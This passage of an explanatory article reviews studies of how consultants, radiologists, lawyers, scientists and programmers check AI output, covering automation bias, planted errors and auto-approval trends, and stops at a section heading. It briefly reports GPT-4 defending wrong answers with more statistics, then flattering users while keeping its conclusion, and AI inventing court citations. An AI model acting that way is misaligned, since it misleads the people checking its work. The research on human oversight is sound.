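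The other 373 consultants got a business case that the researchers designed to be hard for GPT-4. They had to recommend which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

| | Chose the right brand | Average time | Score for coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) |
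|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants who received the overview did worst, perhaps because it encouraged them to rely on the model. But the evidence that the two AI groups differed is weak.

The last column matters most to anyone who reviews such work. The graders didn't know which brand was right, and they preferred the memos written with AI whether or not the recommendation was correct. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI scored 5.3 on average, and those with it scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher, or about 7. Correct memos written without AI scored about 6. A manager who judges memos mainly by how well they are argued therefore loses one of the usual warning signs of poor work.

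GPT-4 is far behind current models, which may well solve this case. But even in their own field, many of the consultants failed to recognise that this task needed closer supervision than others that looked about as hard.

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026, based on a study by Randazzo and colleagues) describes how 244 BCG consultants worked with GPT-4 on a case of the same kind. They all had the same task, and nobody told them how to divide the work. They fell into three groups.

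| Group | Share | What they handed over | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Parts of every step, in a continuing conversation | Questioned the AI, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its own work |
| Centaurs | 14% | Background questions, methods and the polishing of their own text | Did the main analysis themselves |
| Self-automators | 27% | The whole case, in one or two prompts | Made small edits or none |

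Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and both groups' memos were more persuasive than the self-automators'. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of the self-automators submitted the AI's output unchanged.

One centaur asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate over several years, then did the calculation in Excel. This is a sensible division because a formula is easy to verify. Checking a whole recommendation takes much longer, since the consultant has to read the interviews and compare them with the figures, which is most of the job. But the study can't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate, because the consultants chose their own approach and those best at analysis may have preferred to do it themselves. The study also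 had only about 34 centaurs.

The share of self-automators may be higher in ordinary offices. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *3 ways to use AI* that these consultants were unusually diligent and knew researchers were watching. Candelon and colleagues point out that counting accepted outputs wouldn't identify self-automators, because cyborgs also accept outputs, after arguing with the AI for longer.

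Some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check a wrong answer and were convinced by its defence. A related study logged 4,339 prompts from 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate the model's suggestions in this way. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that GPT-4 first answered challenges with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept the conclusion.

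Newer models may give way more readily when challenged, but that wouldn't necessarily make challenging them a better check. If a model defends every answer, or abandons every answer under pressure, its reaction is no evidence of whether a particular answer is right. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation, which in the brand case means opening the interview notes.

Office workers in general seem to check less when they trust the AI more. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. As Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) summarises the result, workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking about its output, and those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Many also said they spent less effort producing material and more verifying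 the AI's output and fitting it into their work.

Checking an AI's work less is reasonable when it rarely makes mistakes, but the survey didn't compare people's confidence with how often the AI was right. It also can't show whether trust made people check less or whether people who dislike checking persuade themselves that the AI is reliable.

### Dividing the work by rule in breast screening

Doctors often decide for themselves how much time to spend on an AI's suggestion. A Swedish trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) took part of this decision away from the individual doctor.

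Under the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, commercial software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A radiologist therefore still read every scan, and the software's score determined only whether a second one read it too.

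The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one procedure or the other. Its final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), compares the rates of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 and 93 cancers.

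The difference of 11 cases, which headlines presented as a 12% reduction, could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show that the new procedure was not appreciably worse, and they succeeded. The other results are more impressive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI procedure reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, and ecancer reports no higher rate of false positives. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing and wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years, which would help explain why interval cancers fell by so much less.

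If every scan normally has two readings, a 44% reduction in workload leaves 1.12 readings per scan, so the software flagged about one scan in eight for a second reading.

A rule like this works because a second reading takes about the same time for every scan but is much more likely to find a missed cancer in some scans than in others. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first radiologist misses a cancer in one of every 200 high-scoring scans and one of every 5,000 others, and that a second radiologist would catch half of those misses. If 12,000 of 100,000 women had high scores, rereading every scan would find about 39 missed cancers, while rereading only the high-scoring scans would find 30 of them with 12% of the effort. The rule would do much worse if the software often gave low scores to scans that radiologists also tend to misread.

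Screening programmes can find out whether such a rule works because they count interval cancers. The count is an imperfect measure of missed errors, since some of these tumours grew after the scan, but most users of AI lack even that. The count comes from one country and one software product. In the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the same rule would increase the number of readings instead of reducing it.

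Other medical work has no such count. A doctor who edits an AI-drafted note of a consultation can easily correct a wrong dose, but will notice a missing symptom only if they remember the patient mentioning it. Otherwise, the omission may never be noticed, or may be noticed only when another doctor relies on the note.

### Skipped checks in court filings

Lawyers use AI for legal research and drafting, and its most visible failures have been citations to court decisions that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material that AI had invented. The list had about 1,600 cases from 35 countries in June 2026, according to the news report *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*. By 10 October it had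 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

The numbers are hard to interpret. Members of the public send in cases, so the list grows partly because more people know about it. A "party" can be someone without a lawyer, so not every case involves a careless professional. Nobody knows how many filings contained AI research that a lawyer had checked properly, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of lawyers skip the check.

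It does show that people skip a quick check. Looking up whether a decision exists takes a minute or two in a legal database. Suppose it takes two minutes and always works, and one citation in 100 is invented. Under the cost model, the lawyer should then look up every citation if dealing with a missed invention would take at least 200 minutes longer than correcting it early. Explaining an invented decision to a judge could easily take that long, before counting any penalty or the loss of a client.

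Some of these lawyers may not have known that AI invents cases. Others may have thought a specialised research product had solved the problem. Many such products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds real documents and then bases its answer on them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that these products still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Even at the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one faulty answer. The products may have improved since then, but a lawyer can't tell from a well-formatted citation whether they have improved enough.

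Checking whether a real decision supports the argument takes much longer. The lawyer has to read it, find the relevant passage, and make sure that no later court has overruled it. Charlotin's list probably underrepresents misreadings of real decisions, because an opponent can show in minutes that a case doesn't exist, while a misleading account of a real case may look like ordinary advocacy. A lawyer who checks only that the cited cases exist may therefore avoid embarrassment but still mislead the court.

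AI errors can also harm people who never chose to use AI. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in a January 2026 ruling that invented citations waste the other side's and the court's time and money, and may damage the reputations of judges credited with opinions they never wrote. Courts have begun to make filers responsible for checking their citations. UNC Law Library mentions a change to one American state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

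### Scientists and the work that piles up

AI has made parts of research much faster without making experiments much faster. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%.

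A laboratory that produces ten ideas a month and can test ten has no backlog. If AI raises the number of ideas to 15, the backlog grows by 60 a year, and the laboratory publishes no more than before unless it gets better at choosing which ideas to test. Testing only the most promising ideas is a kind of spot-check, and it requires an easy way to recognise them.

Checking also used up part of the time that scientists saved. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The effort required varies greatly between fields. Codreanu's example was that formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, but checking a prediction of what a protein does requires making the protein and testing it in a living system.

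Google employs several of the survey's lead researchers and sells AI to scientists. The respondents came from online panels that may have attracted frequent AI users. Both facts give some reason to doubt the estimate of time saved. The complaints about backlogs and checking are easier to believe because they don't make the product look good.

*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), found a similar pattern in more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. In a survey of 251 of them, about 45% said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the AI's value, according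 to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

The one-third figure doesn't measure how often users check answers, because some follow-up messages only ask for a different style, and the records miss checks done elsewhere, such as opening a cited paper or running the code. More than a quarter of the scientists also used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. If they rely on its assessments when they review other people's papers, they are delegating one of the checks scientists use to catch each other's mistakes.

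Scientists who use AI to write code mostly check whether the code runs. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey in which researchers described one recent use of AI for programming and how they had judged the result. Most of the researchers worked at American universities, and 40.5% were student research assistants.

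| How they judged the code | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected the data or text it produced | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Relied on intuition or knowledge of the field | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

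The most common tasks were preparing data and drawing plots. Running the code is a much better check on plots than on data preparation. A researcher can see that a bar is the wrong colour, but code that merges two tables of patients may run without errors while dropping everyone whose name has an accent. Comparing the result with a known one, or counting the rows, could expose the mistake, but few accounts included such a check.

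These figures probably understate how much people checked. The study counted only the checks respondents mentioned, and someone who mentions looking at a plot may not think to add that they also read the code. Most respondents used ChatGPT and very few used coding agents, so habits may have changed since the survey. AI use doesn't fully explain the low rates of testing and review, because only about 29% of respondents regularly used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, in their work generally.

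Researchers' confidence in judging the output was not reliably related to the checking methods they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves and experienced ones did the opposite, but both groups reported similar checks. This is somewhat at odds with Lee and colleagues' finding that self-confidence is associated with more critical thinking. Self-confident people may think harder without changing their methods, or they may only remember thinking harder.

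Speed may also distract from checking. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) draws on the full survey of 868 scientists, including some who didn't use AI. Among those who did, the number of lines of generated code they usually accepted at once best predicted how productive they felt. People who accept more lines may actually get more done, but they can easily see the code they accept, while an error in a published result may take years to surface.

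Scientists also have to look for what an AI has left out. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a literature review that overlooks conflicting evidence or makes claims that the cited papers don't support. A scientist can check a claim by opening the cited paper, but to be sure that nothing important is missing, they would have to repeat the search and would then have saved very little by delegating it.

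### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a stronger check than any of these professions. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes out the definitions, theorem and proof precisely enough for a program to confirm that every step follows from the rules. The program checks the whole proof, whereas software tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

Such a check makes it reasonable to use an AI that usually fails. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on about 9% of them. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard the failed proofs with almost no effort, but a consultant would have no use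 for such an assistant, because finding the good answers would take longer than doing the work.

But only about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People have to read the other 400 or so, which would take one specialist almost eight years at a week per paper. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error the day after releasing them, Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Human readers easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a proof checker will reject one that occurs in the proof.

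The checker can't catch a mistake in the formal statement of a theorem. It confirms only that the proof establishes that statement, so people still have to confirm that the statement means the same as the one in the paper. This can be tricky even for a short statement. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different from what its reader expects. A theorem can also be true only because no object satisfies all its conditions, in which case the proof is valid but the theorem doesn't apply to anything.

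Readers also need to check that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption, and Lean can list the assumptions the proof uses. People who know the field still have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters.

A specialist has much less left to check, perhaps two pages of definitions and statements instead of 60 pages of argument. Those two pages still deserve a full review, particularly when the same AI wrote the statement and the proof. A misunderstanding of the problem could appear in both and pass every automatic check, as it could when an agent writes both the code and its tests.

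### Cost, stakes and who pays for a missed error

| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check | What a missed error can do, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | A formula or a single figure | A recommendation | Cost the client a bad investment |
| Radiologists | Whether the required number of people read a scan | Whether they missed a cancer | Delay a patient's treatment |
| Lawyers | Whether a cited case exists | Whether it supports the argument | Harm the client's case and waste the time of the other side and the court |
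| Scientists | Whether code runs | Whether a result is right, or a prediction holds in the laboratory | Mislead other researchers and people who act on the finding |
| Mathematicians | Whether a formal proof is valid | Whether a proof written in ordinary language is valid | Undermine later results that depend on it |

In all five professions, much of the harm falls on someone other than the person who decides how closely to check. Lawyers face the most personal risk, because an opponent has every reason to look for their mistakes and a judge can penalize them within weeks. A scientist's error may go unnoticed for years. Courts still keep finding invented citations, even though checking a citation takes little effort, which suggests that personal risk and ease of checking are not enough to make people check.

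Breast screening is the reverse case. A second reading takes a specialist's time and usually finds nothing, but the high-scoring scans still get one because the programme assigns it, whether or not anyone is suspicious. This doesn't guarantee that the second radiologist looks carefully, and only studies of missed errors can show how well people read under such a system.

A court rule requiring lawyers to verify their citations is weaker than proof code, which any reader can recheck without trusting the author. The court can't see whether lawyers followed the rule until a citation turns out to be false. Courts could make citations easier to check by requiring each one to link to the decision in an official database. A clerk or a simple program could then find invented cases before a judge read the filing, though someone would still have to read the real ones.

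## How often people catch AI errors

Requiring a second radiologist to read a mammogram or a lawyer to look up a citation doesn't guarantee that either will notice a mistake. To measure how often people do, researchers plant errors in an AI's work and ask professionals to handle it as usual.

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary-care doctors each review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated exercise. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the errors, one per draft, were a wrong medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.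 Only one doctor corrected all four.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the faulty draft without any edits, so at least 20% edited the draft and left the error in place. Doctors who never read the drafts need a reason to read them, but those who read a draft and still miss the blood clot need other help, such as a list of warning signs.

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group writing replies without AI, so their experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made on their own.

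### Where programmers' checks go wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment with a coding agent, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke a requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

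The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced what happened in the other 43 cases.

| How the check failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

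Only six of the 43 failures happened because people didn't check at all. Far more often, people made checks that could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

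Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. That can work, but the person still has to know what the tests cover. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike, so they tested that and found the defect.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking.

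Looking for longer doesn't guarantee a more thorough check either. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 software practitioners reviewing code. People had written all of the code, but when a label attributed a passage to an AI, participants looked at it for up to 60% longer. Their eyes jumped just as far between points, which suggests that they read no more closely. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't count how many of them participants found, so the extra time may still have helped.

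### When wrong advice is worse than none

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite evidence to the contrary. A low catch rate alone doesn't prove this bias, because the person may have found the task too hard. The clearest test compares the same people on the same cases with and without AI.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 mammogram readers from Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with software that marked suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, even though the images were the same.

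Eye tracking suggests that the radiologists kept looking, though they may have looked in different places. On these cancers, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a much smaller drop than the fall in detection. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports another study, in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Leaving an area unmarked therefore acts as advice to look there less, even though the software never declares it healthy.

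The software's false alarms did less harm than its missed cancers. On healthy scans that the software wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with AI and 21% without it. The researchers concluded that software makers should put most effort into reducing missed cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study had only ten readers, who always read the scans without AI first, so the exact size of either effect is uncertain.

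A randomised trial found that doctors are also vulnerable to faulty advice from a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

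Doctors who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They chose the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the bad advice lowered accuracy only in the three cases where it appeared, these doctors were right in about 62% of those cases, so they often resisted or ignored it.

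The trial can't show that the doctors given bad advice would have done better without AI. The comparison group received good advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of useful help. Because every doctor had taken the training course, the trial also can't show whether it helped.

### How far expertise protects

Experience helps most when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were shown suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

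| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still wrong more than half the time. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would see almost no benefit from experience, and might conclude that it didn't need its more experienced and expensive radiologists.

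Skill also mattered among the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The kind of defect mattered even more than skill, with success ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the one about refunds.

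Asking the AI the right question can partly make up for not knowing which errors to look for. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two developers caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One saw at once that the AI's code would let any user edit another user's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a type of attack that the developer hadn't considered. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had weaknesses.

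People are poor at telling when they have missed something. In the Python experiment, programmers left 43 silent defects unfixed and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of them. Their confidence was nearly as high as when they had fixed the defect. Similarly, developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had saved them time when it hadn't. An older study by Neil Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that a similar study by Sandoval and colleagues reached partly conflicting conclusions, so the effect on security is less certain than the risk of overconfidence.

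Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect but missed the other, and on a five-point scale they rated their check of the one they fixed 0.93 points higher on average. Someone deciding whether to look again would therefore do better to ask whether they checked as carefully as they usually do than whether they feel confident.

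### Why people miss more when errors are rare

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when the targets look the same. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having people search cluttered images for particular objects. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labelling images. In one of its studies, labellers missed more than half the targets when 10% of images contained one.

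People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, which can be rational. Suppose a reviewer gives each piece of work a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for sound work and on 2 for faulty work. If a missed error is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold that minimises expected harm is 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)/(20p)], where p is the share of work that is faulty.

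| Share of work that is faulty | Best threshold | Catch rate | False alarms on sound work | Missed errors per 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 99% | 69% | 3 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 92% | 27% | 8 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 58% | 4% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 17% | 0.2% | 0.8 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As errors become rarer, the catch rate falls from 99% to 17% because most alarms would be false. The number of missed errors rises and then falls. A low catch rate on a very reliable AI may therefore not be a concern, unless a single missed error would be disastrous.

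It is less clear how well the effect carries over to text and code. Someone searching images usually knows what the target looks like and has to decide within seconds. A programmer may not know what form a defect will take, but can run the code or come back to it the next day. An automatic test also works the same way after 1,000 passes. The effect probably applies best to quick, repetitive decisions such as approving an agent's commands, where paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

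Neither Biro and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues varied how common errors were, but errors were common in both experiments. 22% of the doctors' drafts were wrong, and the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six Python tasks. If the effect does carry over, people would catch an even smaller share of errors in ordinary work with an AI that makes fewer of them. But they may also be more careful when their work affects real patients and customers.

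In the Python tasks, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. One success may have been enough to relax them again. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, programmers fixed about the same share of silent defects at any point after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce the number of missed errors. In the image-labelling study, pooling several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but it increased misses when targets were rare. If five reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote will miss 68%. If any one of them can stop the work, they will together miss only 8%, but they will raise more false alarms. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so they would miss more than that 8%.

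### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People can resist an AI's suggestion by committing to their own answer first. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think when they might otherwise just agree. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

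A randomised trial found no overall advantage to having doctors diagnose cases before seeing an AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 doctors to diagnose written cases either before or after seeing an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 75% at first and 82% after seeing the analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference in final scores could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the analysis first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

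But the researchers didn't plant any errors, and the AI alone scored 87%. Answering first should help most when the AI is wrong, so this trial provides little evidence about how often people catch errors. It does show that answering first can have a drawback when the AI is usually right.

A doctor who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can tell when the two disagree, but not which is right. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 75%, independently of each other. The doctor alone will be right in 7.5% of cases and the AI alone in 22.5%, so when only one of them is right, it will be the AI three times out of four. Comparing the answers helps only if the doctor looks into disagreements instead of always deferring to the AI or always keeping the first answer.

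Doctors who answered first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, about 9%, though this could be chance. Six of the 43 didn't always follow the procedure, for example by giving the AI the case without their own answer. Excluding these six raises the difference to 92 seconds. Still, 98% of the group enjoyed working with the tool.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's own 48% of the time when the doctor had shared them first, but only 3% of the time when the doctor hadn't. A doctor who wants an independent opinion can therefore write down their answer without showing it to the AI.

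In mammography, answering first means reading the scan without AI, which radiologists already know how to do. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal to record that first impression before the AI's marks appear. Programmers who answered first in full would have to write the code by hand and would lose the benefit of delegation. It takes less work to write down what the program should do in a few awkward cases before reading the agent's code. Anyone who had noted that a charge and an equal refund should come to zero would have had the right test ready.

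### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security routinely uses planted errors. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags, and the screener learns right afterwards whether they caught the fake. This makes targets less rare and shows screeners what they miss.

Feedback on planted errors may help programmers too. In the Python experiment, participants saw the results of their work after three tasks, including any defects they had missed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to check beyond the automatic tests, but their checks were better targeted and they recognised more of the defects those checks exposed. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap. Everyone received the feedback, so practice or suspicion of the experiment could explain part of the gain, and nobody measured whether the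 gain lasted.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tried planted errors on a larger scale, with 917 students in a programming course. Whenever an AI produced correct code, the system tried to replace it with a slightly broken version that the student had to repair. Students said they became more careful about checking. But they knew from failing tests that something was wrong, so they practised finding and repairing faults, which is a different skill from noticing a fault when no test fails.

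Teams can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors their reviewers miss. Suppose a team plants 50 errors, and reviewers find 30 of them along with 12 real ones. Their catch rate is 60%, so there were probably about 20 real errors, eight of which they missed. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, the estimate of missed errors will be too low.

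In the model above, planting errors to raise the share of faulty work from 1% to 10% increases the catch rate from 58% to 92%, but reviewers raise about 60 more false alarms for every additional real error they catch. That isn't worthwhile for reviewers who already correctly treat one missed error as being as bad as 20 false alarms. Planting makes sense when reviewers have stopped looking, or when they give too little weight to harm that falls on others. The team also has to remove every planted error before the work goes out.

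### Making errors quicker to find

Most of the failed checks in the Python experiment were aimed at the wrong thing, so showing people where to look would probably have helped them more than telling them to be careful. Dissanayake and colleagues propose, but didn't test, coding tools that make clear what a passed test establishes and highlight the requirements it leaves untested.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on another trial, which tested a way of directing doctors' attention. In it, 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence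 interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the display helped, or what happens when the traffic light is wrong.

Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations don't consistently reduce this automation bias, according to the review, and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. More information also takes longer to read. In the mammogram study, readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

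Omissions, such as a symptom missing from a clinical note, need a different layout. With a list of facts from the consultation, a doctor can look for each one in the note instead of relying on memory. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this approach with AI judges on pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one missing a fact. Judges that checked a list fact by fact scored the incomplete note lower about 79% of the time, while the best judge that assessed the note as a whole did so 53% to 65% of the time. Doctors may also benefit from a list, provided that it is complete.

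## How habits change with experience and with better models

Most experiments on catching errors record a single encounter with an AI, but at work people use AI for months or years while developers keep replacing the model. How closely someone checks the AI's output in the first week may not reliably predict how closely they check it a year later.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude Code records to trace how users' habits change with experience. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and groups their sessions by how much they had already used the product. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

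| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The longest turns also grew. The duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth came from a very small part of the work. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

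### From approving each step to stepping in

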